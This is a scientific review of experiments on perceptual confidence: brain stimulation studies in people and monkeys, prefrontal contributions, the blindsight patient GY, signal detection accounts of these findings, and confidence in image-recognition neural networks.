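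The evidence is weaker for the trials that most resemble an ordinary confidence-accuracy dissociation. When both intervals contained bars and accuracy was equal, people chose the stimulated interval 52% of the time, which did not differ reliably from the unaware observer's 58% or the aware observer's 44%. The case for unawareness therefore depends heavily on blank displays, where a faint phosphene could also have made an interval seem "more visible". Peters and colleagues consider phosphenes an unlikely explanation because they chose the pulse strength by how well it hid stimuli, but did not rule them out.

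People who felt a pulse might also have assumed that they must have seen something. An earlier pilot makes this explanation less likely, although it included only 13 people. Its coil holder did not follow head movements, so the pulses often missed their target and generally did not lower accuracy. After the researchers excluded the one pulse time that did impair vision, people in the pilot showed no reliable preference for the stimulated interval.

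Peters and Lau made the same comparison in 2015 using visual masking, in which patterns shown just before and after a target make it harder to see. People in that study judged visibility about as well as an ideal observer. One possible reason for the difference is that people see the mask, whereas a pulse disturbs processing without passing through the eyes. A direct test would give the same people masks and pulses that reduce accuracy equally.

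The results also complicate the explanation that Rahnev's group gave in 2012. They expected people to keep their cutoffs only when the change in accuracy was too small to notice, and cited an experiment in which stronger pulses cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points and lowered awareness. Peters's pulses reduced accuracy far more than Rahnev's, yet people still seemed to make almost no adjustment to their cutoffs.

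### Adding motion evidence in monkeys

An electrode can stimulate neurons much more selectively than a TMS pulse, which affects many kinds of neurons at once. In MT and MST, the motion areas where Zylberberg's group recorded, neurons that prefer the same direction lie close together, so a small current can add evidence for one answer.

Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, stimulated 63 cortical sites in two monkeys while the animals judged the direction of moving dots. A weak current accompanied the motion on a random half of trials. On some trials the monkeys could take a smaller, guaranteed reward instead of answering, and they did so most often when the direction was ambiguous.

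Stimulating neurons that prefer, for example, rightward motion made monkeys answer "right" more often, as if the dots had about 11 percentage points more rightward coherence. It also made the monkeys take the sure reward less often when the motion was rightward and more often when it was leftward. Across stimulation sites, the shift in choices correlated closely with the shift in sure-reward decisions (r = 0.87). Confidence followed the combined evidence from the dots and the stimulation.

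Stimulation also reduced sensitivity to motion by 17%, and monkeys took the sure reward slightly less often on the most ambiguous displays. These changes were smaller than the main shift, but Rahnev's review describes only them when it summarizes the experiment as one in which stimulation lowered accuracy and raised confidence. Fetsch and colleagues attribute both changes to extra noise. Adding coherent motion to the display in 42 separate sessions reproduced the main shift but neither of these changes, which suggests that the noise came from the current.

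The researchers also tested their model more stringently than Rahnev's was tested. They estimated the effects of stimulation from the sure-reward decisions alone, then used those estimates to predict the left-right choices. The predictions fitted the choices well. Letting the cutoff for taking the sure reward change with stimulation did not improve the model enough to justify the added complexity. Because stimulated and unstimulated trials came in random order, the monkeys could not have chosen a different cutoff for each kind in advance.

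Raising the current from 7.5 to 75 microamps at eight sites had a different effect. The stronger current activated neurons with many different preferences, which diluted the signal. The monkeys became less accurate and took the sure reward on 49% of trials instead of 45%. So they could report lower confidence when stimulation weakened their evidence, and the small rise with weak currents was not just due to an inability to opt out more often.

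*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* (2018) describes an experiment that used light to silence small groups of MT neurons with similar preferences. This changed both choices and confidence, but the effects weakened during each session, perhaps because later brain areas learned to rely less on the silenced neurons. The effects of prolonged stimulation may therefore reflect the brain's compensation as well as the original disturbance.

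These experiments are strong evidence that choice and confidence draw on the same sensory signals, but they don't rule out a second-order account. In Fleming and Daw's model, the choice uses x and the rating uses y. Both x and y could depend on MT, in which case stimulating MT would shift both the choice and the rating. Zylberberg and colleagues point out that the TMS and electrode studies inferred the extra noise from behaviour rather than measuring it in neurons.

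### Interfering with the movement

*Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* (Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues, 2015) applied the pulses to the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps turn what people see into movements. People gave one answer with the left hand and the other with the right. Each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, and each person received pulses on only one side. A pulse on the left therefore reached the area for the chosen movement when the person answered with the right hand, and the area for the rejected movement when they answered with the left.

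This design controls for the side effects of stimulation, because the clicks and taps were the same on both kinds of trial. People also couldn't prepare a different confidence cutoff for each kind, because their own answer determined which kind each trial was.

Seventeen people judged which side of the screen contained a grating, and another 18 judged whether a central grating was horizontal or vertical. In both experiments, pulses to the brain area for the movement they did not choose reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers (p = 0.01 in each). Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) was also lower on these trials across the two experiments (p = 0.02). Pulses to the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly, had no such effect in another 17 people.

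Fleming and colleagues emphasize that people became less confident in correct answers. But their regression for the first experiment implies that pulses before the response lowered confidence in correct answers by only about 0.03 on a four-point scale, while raising confidence in errors by 0.19. In the second experiment, confidence fell by 0.19 for correct answers and rose by 0.13 for errors. Noisier ratings would produce this pattern, a possibility the researchers also raise. It is therefore more accurate to say that confidence became less informative than that people became less confident.

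Half of the pulses came 100 milliseconds after the stimulus and half came just after the key press, and the timing did not reliably change their effect on confidence. A pulse after the key press can't alter the evidence behind the choice, so it must have affected something the confidence rating still depended on. The support for this is incomplete, because metacognitive efficiency fell reliably only with the earlier pulses, although the difference between the two timings was not reliable.

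Accuracy did not change reliably, but the measurement was imprecise. For pulses before the response, the standard error in the first experiment allows a difference of about six percentage points in either direction. That is more than twice the loss in accuracy that Rahnev's group found after stimulating the visual cortex. The researchers also had no brain scans to guide the coil, so they found the spot where a pulse made the hand or arm twitch and moved the coil three centimetres forward.

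### The disputed role of the prefrontal cortex

Many researchers expect any separate stage for confidence to involve the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Rounis and colleagues reported support for this in 2010. According to *Response to Ruby et al*, they found that theta-burst stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), in the upper, outer part of the frontal lobe, made people's confidence ratings worse at separating correct answers from errors. The experimenters designed the task to keep accuracy constant.

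*Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2017) did not reproduce this impairment in either of its two experiments. The first compared separate groups of people and included real stimulation of a control site. The second tested the DLPFC again by comparing each person with themselves, which removes stable differences between people. Researchers from the original study criticized the replication, and Bor's laboratory published a response.

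Later experiments give the idea some support. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported by function of the lateral prefrontal cortex* used each participant's brain scan to position the coil, and compared prefrontal stimulation with stimulation of an area that processes touch. Prefrontal stimulation impaired people's ability to assess their judgements of a face's orientation, but not of its emotion. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection in monkeys*, pulses lowered metacognitive efficiency in both animals compared with sham pulses when delivered during the judgement, but not when delivered while the monkeys were wagering on their answers. Any effect of prefrontal stimulation therefore seems to depend on the task and the timing.

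Rahnev notes that studies that stimulated the prefrontal cortex repeatedly before the task typically found no change in average confidence, which would fit extra noise in the ratings. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, which also simulated TMS in a neural network, offers an explanation based on standard detection theory.

In 2018, Shekhar and Rahnev lowered people's average confidence without changing their accuracy by delivering three pulses in quick succession to the DLPFC during the trial. Stimulating the anterior prefrontal cortex, which is further forward, made confidence ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only in the second half of each block. In Georgia Tech's *I Saw That. Brain Mechanisms Create Confidence About Things Seen*, Shekhar explains that the anterior area takes evidence from the DLPFC and matches it to a level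 of confidence.

Xue and colleagues (2023) found the opposite effect at the same DLPFC site, where a single pulse delivered at various times between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the stimulus raised confidence without changing accuracy. According to Rahnev, three pulses inhibit the area, whereas researchers presume that one pulse excites it. If so, the two results are consistent. But under this assumption the same theory could explain a change in either direction, so the explanation would be more convincing if someone had measured how one pulse and three pulses each affected the DLPFC.

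Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulation in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Changes Subjective Evaluation of Percepts*, also found evidence of lower confidence after repeated stimulation. People described many more of their answers as guesses after stimulation of the right DLPFC, but not after sham stimulation or stimulation of a control site.

### A separate stage or a different cutoff?

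Stimulating sensory areas changes both choices and confidence, while stimulating the DLPFC during a trial seems to change only confidence. Quite different internal changes can produce the same behaviour, so this difference is not enough to show that the DLPFC evaluates decisions made elsewhere.

Suppose an observer's evidence for a rightward stimulus has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1, and the observer reports high confidence when the evidence is above 1 or below −1.

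| Change inside the observer | Correct answers | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 44% |
| Noise before the choice rises by 12% | 75% | 47% |
| Signal and confidence cutoffs both shrink by 11% | 75% | 47% |
| Evidence used for the rating, but not the choice, shrinks by 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Confidence cutoffs rise by 11% | 77% | 39% |

In the last two rows, confidence falls while accuracy stays the same, as in Shekhar and Rahnev's experiment. The weaker evidence might reach a separate stage that evaluates the choice, but an observer with a single evidence variable and stricter cutoffs behaves the same way.

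Mixing stimulated and control trials at random doesn't solve this, because the pulse might move the cutoffs directly. Rahnev and colleagues mention an earlier argument that the prefrontal cortex may help set these cutoffs. If it does, stimulating it could change confidence without disrupting any re-evaluation of the decision.

Pulses to the front of the head can also twitch the facial muscles. A pulse to the top of the head feels different, so it makes a poor comparison. Discomfort might lower confidence after three pulses, but it hardly explains why a single pulse raised it.

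Sample sizes also limit the sensory results. Rahnev's group tested 11 people but left out four who saw no phosphenes and one who performed at chance. The more than 50,000 trials behind Fetsch's conclusions give precise estimates for two monkeys but little evidence of how much other animals would differ. Researchers also don't know exactly which visual area a TMS pulse affects. Work cited by Rahnev and colleagues suggests that pulses to the back of the head are more likely to act on areas neighbouring the primary visual cortex, although experimenters often assume they act on the primary visual cortex itself.

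A better test for a second-order process would be to ask people whether they think they have just made a mistake. The scales used by Fleming's and Rahnev's groups ran only from low to high confidence, so people could not report that they were probably wrong. If a prefrontal pulse stopped people from noticing errors but left their original choices equally accurate, a shifted cutoff between low and high confidence would not be enough to explain the result. Evidence arriving after the choice could still explain it, so the experimenter would also need to cut off or measure that evidence.

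## Blindsight: correct answers without confidence

TMS disturbs the visual cortex only briefly, but injuries and strokes can do lasting damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for signals from the eyes. People with this damage say they see nothing in the matching part of their visual field. If only one side of the brain is damaged, they are blind in the opposite half of the visual field and see normally in the other half.

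Some people who are blind on one side after damage to the visual cortex can still answer questions about things they say they can't see. When an experimenter makes them guess whether a line on their blind side is horizontal or vertical, they are right much more often than chance would predict. Researchers call this blindsight, and many consider it the best evidence that people can use visual information without being aware of it. It also raises the possibility that a person can make good decisions from internal evidence they cannot evaluate.

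### The classic patients

In 1974, Weiskrantz and colleagues described DB, a patient with damage to V1 on the right who said he saw nothing on the left. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, he was first asked to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched its position only weakly. He did much better when he pointed, especially if the target was large. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one.

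GY, the most studied blindsight patient, lost almost all of his left V1 after a traffic accident at the age of eight. Phillips quotes him in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* as saying that he used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. Yet in some conditions he can judge the direction of motion on his blind side almost perfectly.

In 1983, Campion, Latto and Smith considered more ordinary explanations in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* Light might scatter inside the eye and reach the healthy part of the visual field, or islands of V1 might have survived. Scans of GY's brain show a small surviving part of V1 on the damaged side, though it serves the centre of vision. Nobody has carefully mapped DB's damage, because he has metal clips in his brain. Patients might also have weak conscious vision and be cautious about reporting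 it. Researchers still argue most about this last explanation.

### How caution can look like blindsight

Suppose a patient has internal evidence x about whether a stimulus appeared. The evidence averages 0 for a blank display and 1.5 for a stimulus, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so d′ is 1.5. An unbiased observer would report a stimulus when x is above 0.75, halfway between the averages. The patient is used to much clearer vision on the other side of the visual field, and reports a stimulus only when x is above 2.75.

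In a forced-choice test, the stimulus appears in one of two intervals and the patient says which. They pick the interval with the larger x, so the cutoff doesn't affect their answer. The probability of being right is Φ(d′/√2), or 86%.

| | Cutoff at 0.75 | Cutoff at 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| "Seen" when a stimulus is present | 77% | 11% |
| "Seen" when the display is blank | 23% | 0.3% |
| Correct in forced choice | 86% | 86% |

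The cautious patient denies seeing almost every stimulus but usually picks the right interval. Even on trials where they would have said "nothing there" for both intervals, they pick correctly 84% of the time. The same applies to other judgements, since a line too faint to pass the cutoff can still provide more evidence for "horizontal" than for "vertical".

A cutoff of 2.75 is 2 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the criterion c is 2. *Blindsight and visual awareness* (Azzopardi and Cowey, 1998) reports about the same value for GY when he had to say whether a stimulus was present, and a value of about 0 when he had to choose between two intervals. GY was extremely cautious about saying that a stimulus was present, and studies that compare only the percentage of "seen" reports with the percentage of correct guesses can't separate such caution from a lack of awareness.

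### When caution is not enough

The model also makes a prediction that does not depend on the cutoff. In forced choice, the difference between the two intervals averages +1.5 or −1.5 and has a standard deviation of √2. This gives

d′ (forced choice) = √2 × d′ (yes-no)

In an experiment published in 1997, the same two researchers found that GY broke this rule for static targets on his blind side. His forced-choice sensitivity was higher than the rule allows given his yes-no sensitivity, while healthy people followed the rule. Michel and Lau note in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that GY also followed it on his normal side, and on his blind side when the targets moved. A cautious criterion alone can therefore explain his blindsight for moving targets, but not for static ones.

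Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's cutoff for static targets might wander from trial to trial. If the cutoff has a standard deviation of τ, the measured yes-no sensitivity is

d′ / √(1 + τ²)

so a true d′ of 1.5 would look like 1.06 if τ were 1. Forced choice would be unaffected. Phillips accepts this explanation and adds that healthy people do not always follow the √2 rule either. Michel and Lau ask why the cutoff would wander only for static targets. In their view, GY has no conscious experience of static targets that could help him keep his cutoff steady.

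*Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) reports a similar gap in two monkeys after V1 was removed on one side. In the forced-choice task, the monkeys looked towards a target in one of two positions. In the yes-no task, some trials had no target, and on those the monkeys had to keep looking at the centre. The predicted figures below assume that a monkey either located the target or guessed, so 90% correct would mean it located 80% of targets.

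| | Correct in forced choice | Predicted correct in yes-no task | Actual correct in yes-no task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey T, blind side | 94% | 88% | 51% |
| Monkey A, blind side | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| Monkey T, normal side with faint targets | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| Monkey A, normal side with faint targets | 91% | 82% | 84% |

Caution about reporting a target could also lower scores in the yes-no task. Yoshida and Isa varied how often targets appeared, which made the monkeys more or less willing to respond, and estimated sensitivity from the hits and false alarms. On the blind side, sensitivity was still lower in the yes-no task than in forced choice. For faint targets on the normal side, sensitivity did not differ reliably between the tasks.

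On the blind side, the monkeys were biased towards responding, although this was statistically reliable in only one of them. Excessive caution therefore can't explain their missed targets. A cutoff that varied across trials still could, and because the monkeys were responding for juice, their responses don't necessarily reflect what they saw.

### Betting on the answers

If GY lacks confidence in his correct answers, he should be unwilling to bet on them. In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had him say whether a stimulus was present and then place a small or large bet on his answer, a method called post-decision wagering. He was right 70% of the time but, as Phillips reports, bet optimally only 48% of the time. The researchers concluded that GY was not aware that his answers were correct.

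Some people are reluctant to bet even when they think they are probably right, because losing money feels worse than winning the same amount feels good. Suppose a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain. A larger bet is worth making only if the probability p of being right satisfies

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold for making the large bet is a 50% chance of being correct when λ = 1, and 75% when λ = 3. If losses count three times as much as gains (λ = 3), a first-order observer who is right 70% of the time in a left-or-right task will make the large bet on only 43% of correct answers, even if they know exactly how reliable each answer is.

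They will also make the large bet on only 19% of errors. The frequency of large bets is therefore less informative than how well bets separate right answers from wrong ones. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) criticizes the statistical test in the 2007 experiment because the test could not allow for a partial link between bets and accuracy. GY might have had some insight into his answers, but less than a sighted person would.

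Another weakness of the payoffs was that anyone who was right more often than not could maximize their expected winnings by always making the large bet, even with no idea which answers were right.

### Equal accuracy on both sides

Comparing GY's blind side with his normal side avoids many of these problems. In *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*, Persaud, Davidson and colleagues (2011) equalized his accuracy on the two sides by showing low-contrast stimuli on his normal side and high-contrast ones on his blind side. Michel and Lau report that he was aware of 43% of the stimuli on his normal side but only 3% on his blind side. In healthy people, stronger stimuli usually raise confidence when accuracy is equal, but GY was far less aware of the stronger stimuli.

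GY bet on his answers equally often on both sides of his visual field. If we take bets as the measure of confidence, his average confidence matched his accuracy, and only his reported awareness failed to match it. But his bets separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the blind side. Michel and Lau conclude that he knew he generally did well there but could not tell which individual answers were right.

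The equal betting rates make loss aversion an unlikely explanation for this difference, since it should affect both sides. However, noise could have entered the evidence after each choice, or GY's standard for betting could have varied more on the blind side. Phillips also cites Maniscalco and Lau's observation that GY's bets seemed to track his accuracy better than chance even on the blind side, so his ability to evaluate his answers there, though impaired, may not have been absent.

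Phillips objects that vision can differ even when accuracy is equal. A colour-blind driver can recognise a red traffic light by its position, while someone who cannot perceive shapes can recognise it by its colour. Similarly, GY might use a strange, indistinct experience on his blind side and a clear image on his normal side. He could be equally accurate with both but willing to call only the clear image "seeing".

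Michel and Lau reply that healthy people find it hard to use different criteria for different places. But GY might need only one criterion. Suppose the evidence for a stimulus has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 on his normal side, and a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on his blind side. If blank displays average 0, d′ is 1.5 on each side. If he reports awareness whenever the evidence exceeds 1.68, he will report it for 43% of stimuli on his normal side and 3% on his blind side.

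These numbers are illustrative, and other combinations would fit too. They show that variance neglect could produce the whole difference in awareness if the damage had weakened the signals and GY had never adjusted his cutoff. Michel and Lau describe a similar possibility. The equal betting needs a separate explanation, which may be that GY had learned from years of experiments that he does well on his blind side.

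Persaud and colleagues also scanned GY's brain and found more activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortices for stimuli on his normal side. They suggest this activity may reflect his better ability to distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones. But he also reported awareness far more often on that side, so the activity could reflect awareness, confidence or the process of forming a report.

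### Attempts to produce blindsight in healthy people

In 2006, Lau and Passingham looked for a milder version of blindsight in people with undamaged brains. They showed a square or a diamond, followed by an outline (the mask) that made the shape harder to see. This kind of masking works best at intermediate delays, so a short delay and a long one can produce the same accuracy. People identified the shape equally well when the mask began 33 or 104 milliseconds after the shape, but they reported seeing it more often at the longer delay. Lau and Passingham called this "relative blindsight".

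However, Jannati and Di Lollo showed in 2012 that the two displays look different. At the long delay, people see two objects. At the short delay, the shape and mask blend into what seems to be a single object, so people can work out the shape and still reasonably say that they did not see the shape itself. Phillips suggests that differences in appearance might also explain why people are more confident about strong gratings in experiments like Koizumi's and Samaha's.

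Other researchers have used TMS to produce something like blindsight. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* (Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris, 2013) tested whether the effect arose only because people were cautious about reporting that they had seen something. The researchers showed a tilted bar on two thirds of trials and delivered a pulse 100 milliseconds later, either to the visual cortex or to the top of the head. People said whether they had seen the bar and then guessed its tilt.

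In the second of three experiments, ten students said they hadn't seen the tilt on some trials but still had to guess it. When the pulse went to the visual cortex, they guessed correctly on 63% of these trials, which would count as blindsight by the usual standard. They did better, at 75%, when the pulse went to the top of the head as a control. Forced-choice d′ was slightly lower than yes-no d′ at both sites, and the size of this gap did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.77).

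Detecting a bar and judging its tilt use partly different information, so d′ need not be exactly the same in both tasks. But if the pulse had removed awareness and left unconscious vision intact, it should have reduced yes-no sensitivity more than forced-choice sensitivity. Lloyd and colleagues found no sign of this in any of their experiments, although each was small.

Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, tested for blindsight without asking people whether they saw the stimulus. On each trial, nine people viewed two intervals, one with a masked grating and the other with only the mask. They judged the tilt in both, even though one judgement had to be a guess, and bet on the answer they trusted more. Someone with blindsight would judge the grating's tilt correctly more often than chance but bet on that interval only half the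 time.

Nobody showed this pattern. As soon as people could judge the tilt above chance, they also bet on the interval with the grating above chance. When they were right about the tilt 75% of the time, they bet on that interval 69% of the time. A simulated ideal observer also did worse at betting, because a bet compares two noisy intervals while the tilt judgement needs only one, so the gap does not mean that people lacked insight.

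Peters and Lau counted any feeling that tracked accuracy as awareness, even a non-visual hunch. But they got the same result in a control experiment that asked which interval was more visible. According to *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, other experiments with masking have also found that reports and performance agree. These results cast doubt on claims of blindsight in healthy people. They are less relevant to GY, because masking a stimulus does not damage V1.

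### Degraded vision or unconscious vision?

Phillips argues that patients with blindsight do see consciously on their blind side, but that the experience is so poor and so unlike normal vision that they hesitate to call it seeing. If so, their reports should depend on how the question is worded, as Stoerig and Barth found with the patient GY in 2001. They flashed a bright light in different parts of his blind field. He hardly ever pressed a button when told to press it if he "saw" something, but he responded to lights across large parts of the field when told to press it if he was "aware" of something.

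GY has also described his experience as seeing. He said he was "seeing a lot" in a 1997 experiment by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz, in which he knew where a black circle might appear and had to say in which interval it flashed. He was 98% and 97% correct at two locations, and reported awareness on 65% and 62% of trials.

Michel and Lau agree that patients are sometimes aware that something has appeared, but this vague awareness would not help GY tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. He might also have learned that his eye movements tend to accompany a stimulus, and use them to infer that something appeared. Michel and Lau cite a patient who reported awareness on more than half of the trials but performed at chance on four of five tasks, so the awareness evidently did not provide the information needed to answer.

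Another experiment seems to support unconscious vision more directly. In 2008, Persaud and Cowey asked GY to say where a grating was *not*. With high-contrast gratings on his blind side, he chose the grating's actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was asked where it was (64%). Persaud and Cowey reasoned that he would have avoided that location if he had been aware of the grating.

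Phillips suggests another explanation, that GY might have planned to pick the location with more evidence and switch only if he clearly saw the grating. If his standard for seeing it was very cautious, he would hardly ever switch. This strategy would produce the same result, but it is an odd one for someone asked to find the empty location, and the experiment gives no independent evidence that he used it.

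Much of the dispute is about what a criterion is. Phillips argues that the patient has a conscious signal and a standard for reporting it, so it is simpler not to add an unconscious signal. He makes this the general starting point in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021). Michel and Lau propose a second, perceptual criterion, which is the level sensory activity must reach before a person experiences anything. On their account, instructions and rewards change what people report but not this level.

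Michel and Lau point out that changing activity in the visual cortex of mice can shift the animals' criterion with little effect on sensitivity. The changes came on unpredictable presentations, so the mice could hardly have adjusted their standard for responding in time. This is good evidence that a measured criterion can have a sensory cause, but the mice could not report what they experienced.

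They also mention that perceptual biases usually change people's confidence, while response biases need not. By that test, GY's equal betting on the two sides supports Phillips, but only weakly, because GY may have bet according to what he knew about his general performance.

Michel and Lau's best objection is that Phillips's position is hard to test. If every difference in criterion counts as a difference in reporting, no experiment with equal sensitivity could show a difference in awareness. But their own account has the reverse problem, because nobody can locate a perceptual criterion from "seen" and "not seen" reports alone when a cautious reporting standard can produce the same answers.

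GY may also be unusual. *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* found that patients' reported awareness correlated with their performance on the blind side even before they began a six-month training programme. It concludes that the classic description of blindsight may not fit most of these patients. Michel and Lau would expect this, since they regard true blindsight as rare. But the case for vision without awareness then depends heavily on a few people and on particular stimuli.

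### Separating a shifted criterion from a failed evaluation

*Deflating inflation* describes Ko and Lau's account, in which poor metacognition explains blindsight. It objects that Ko and Lau assumed, without argument, that criteria and confidence ratings reveal what patients experience. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking only whether patients can evaluate the evidence behind their choices. The answer would be useful even if it didn't settle what patients experience.

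One approach rewards patients for reporting faint stimuli. In the earlier example, lowering the cutoff from 2.75 to 0.75 raises "seen" reports from 11% to 77% for stimuli, but only from 0.3% to 23% for blanks. A patient with a shifted criterion should show this kind of change. If "seen" reports rose equally for stimuli and blanks, the patient would just be saying "yes" more often, so the number of false alarms is as important as the number of stimuli reported.

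Having the patient compare two answers would remove the criterion entirely. The experimenter would show two lines of equal strength on the blind side, one after the other, and ask the patient to judge the orientation of each and say which answer they trusted more. Both intervals need a line because GY can already tell which of two intervals contains a stimulus. If one were blank, he could choose the other without knowing whether he had judged the line correctly.

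A first-order observer who was right 75% of the time would be right on 83% of the answers they preferred and 67% of the others, regardless of their cutoff for "seen". If the patient could not evaluate the evidence at all, both figures would be 75%. Noise in the comparison would put the figures in between, so a partial loss of this ability would be hard to interpret.

A complete loss would show that the patient's confidence does not come from the evidence behind their choices, which a strict first-order account cannot explain. It would not show that the patient has a working second-order process, because damage to V1 might have cut off a system that normally evaluates decisions, or the patient's choices and confidence might depend on different visual pathways.

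## Running the experiments on image-recognition networks

Researchers can read every internal quantity in an artificial neural network on every trial, and they can change any of them directly. With people and monkeys, they have to infer the internal evidence from answers, bets and recordings of small parts of the brain. An image-recognition network passes an image through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number, called its activation. The last layer produces the network's answer. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on labelled images.

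To repeat an experiment on a network, the experimenter has to decide which of its numbers to treat as confidence, what will vary from trial to trial, and how to keep accuracy equal.

### Confidence without a rating scale

A network that chooses between "left" and "right" can end in a single raw score, z. It answers "right" if z is positive and "left" if z is negative. A standard formula converts the score into a confidence between 50% and 100%:

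confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|))

A score of 1 gives 73% confidence in "right", and a score of −1 gives 73% confidence in "left". This network is a first-order observer because its answer and its confidence both come from the same score.

The experimenter can also add a second output and train it to predict whether the network's answer is correct. The network might learn to evaluate its answers separately or just reuse the evidence behind them, and the experimenter has to examine the network's internal computations to tell which.

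Both measures may differ from human ratings. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* compared seven ways of computing confidence from one network with the ratings of 60 people, who judged which of eight handwritten digits they saw in a noisy image. The rule that best fit people's ratings used the difference in raw evidence between the two leading digits. The usual output probability, which weighs the leading digit against all the others, ranked sixth, just behind the positive-evidence computation. When there are only two possible answers, this probability depends entirely on the difference between their scores (the logit difference, in language models), so it ranks trials in the same order as the best-fitting rule.

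### Replacing trial-to-trial noise

A standard network gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so it can't show the simplest departure from stimulus strength, in which a person's confidence varies across identical displays. Most experimenters create variation by adding fresh random noise to each image instead. They also train many copies of a network from different random starting weights and treat the copies as participants. With enough copies, even a small effect gives a tiny p-value, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on the starting weights but not that it is large.

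Training gives each weight in RTNet, the network in the digit study, a range of likely values. The network draws new weights from these ranges at every time step, so the same image produces different evidence at each step. RTNet adds up the evidence for each digit until one total reaches a threshold, and the number of steps this takes gives its response time. Experimenters can also vary the evidence by adding random numbers to the activations in one layer, as they do when they simulate brain stimulation.

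The source of the noise matters for theories about whether observers take it into account. Noise in an image is visible, so a network could in principle measure it and lower its confidence. People also have noise in their own nerve cells, which isn't visible in the display.

### Stronger stimuli at equal accuracy

Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, ran overall-strength experiments on three kinds of network. One was small, with four layers. The other two, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, are much deeper and had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. For each task, the researchers trained 25 copies of each network on 10,000 images with a wide range of contrasts and noise levels, and they used the output score to measure confidence.

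The networks judged whether a pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in three tasks:

| Task | Change that adds signal | Change that makes the task harder |
|---|---|---|
| Average tilt of eight striped patches | Higher contrast | More varied tilts |
| Tilt of the stronger of two overlaid gratings | Higher contrast of the stronger grating | Higher contrast of the weaker grating |
| Tilt of one grating in noise | Higher contrast | More noise |

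The first two tasks came from the experiments on people by Herce Castañón's and Koizumi's groups. The third resembles Samaha's.

For each of three strength levels, the researchers fixed the contrast and searched for the amount of variability, noise or opposing contrast that brought average accuracy to about 70%. They had to search because the noise required did not always grow in proportion to the contrast. When they tripled the contrast of the single grating from 0.05 to 0.15, it took almost three times as much noise to bring the small network back to 70% (1.21 instead of 0.42), but only about twice as much for ResNet-50 (0.61 instead of 0.29). Tripling both contrast and noise would therefore have made ResNet-50 less accurate. In people, scaling up the whole display tends to improve accuracy because of noise from the eye and brain.

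Accuracy did not differ reliably between strength levels in any of the nine combinations of network and task. The smallest p-value was 0.07, for the small network with overlaid gratings. Confidence was higher for the strongest stimuli than for the weakest in all nine combinations (p < 0.0001 each).

The networks were also badly overconfident. Their average confidence was usually above 90%, but they were right only 70% of the time. This may be partly because the test images were much harder than the training images, on which the networks had exceeded 89% accuracy. Shekhar and Rahnev corrected the overconfidence by dividing every score by a constant. This lowered the small network's average confidence from 97% to 74%, but the difference between strong and weak stimuli remained.

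They found the cause in the output layer. For each strength level, they measured the distance between the average scores for the two tilts and how much the scores varied around each average. Both increased with stimulus strength in every network and task. In the small network, they tested the two parts of the manipulation separately. Higher contrast moved the averages apart, while more variability brought them closer and spread the scores out. Increasing both moved the averages apart and spread the scores out, which left accuracy about the same.

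The effect on confidence follows from the formula. Suppose z averages −0.5 for one tilt and +0.5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The network is right on 69% of trials, and its average confidence is also 69%. If both averages and the standard deviation double, accuracy stays at 69% but average confidence rises to 80%. Halving z on every trial would correct the network's confidence for the strong stimuli but make it underconfident about the weak ones.

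The network's version of variance neglect is that it uses the same formula to turn z into confidence for every image, just as an observer might use the same confidence cutoffs in every condition.

In the networks, strengthening only one of two stimuli also raised d′ but lowered meta-d′ for answers that named the other, a pattern that Maniscalco and colleagues had taken as support for the positive-evidence computation. Each kind of network showed this pattern in two of the three tasks. The exceptions were the overlaid gratings for the small network and the single grating in noise for the two deep networks. Shekhar and Rahnev do not know why this effect is less consistent than the rise in confidence.

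### What the networks rule out

A network with one output score shows the positive-evidence bias. It has only the combined score when it produces its confidence, so it can't ignore the opposing evidence at that point, and it has no separate, second-order process that evaluates the answer. The bias in people is therefore not evidence of a second-order process. People might still have one, or compute confidence from the positive evidence alone, but researchers need other evidence to show either.

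Shekhar and Rahnev rule out the need for a special rule applied after the decision. The evidence may still count unequally, because the networks' earlier layers could give more weight to the stronger signal before combining everything into z.

### Where networks and people disagree

Shekhar and Rahnev also tested the networks on the red-or-blue task from Boldt's experiment. People in that experiment were less confident when the average colour was clearer and the colours varied more. The networks were more confident in that condition, at matched accuracy, and their scores were again further apart and more spread out.

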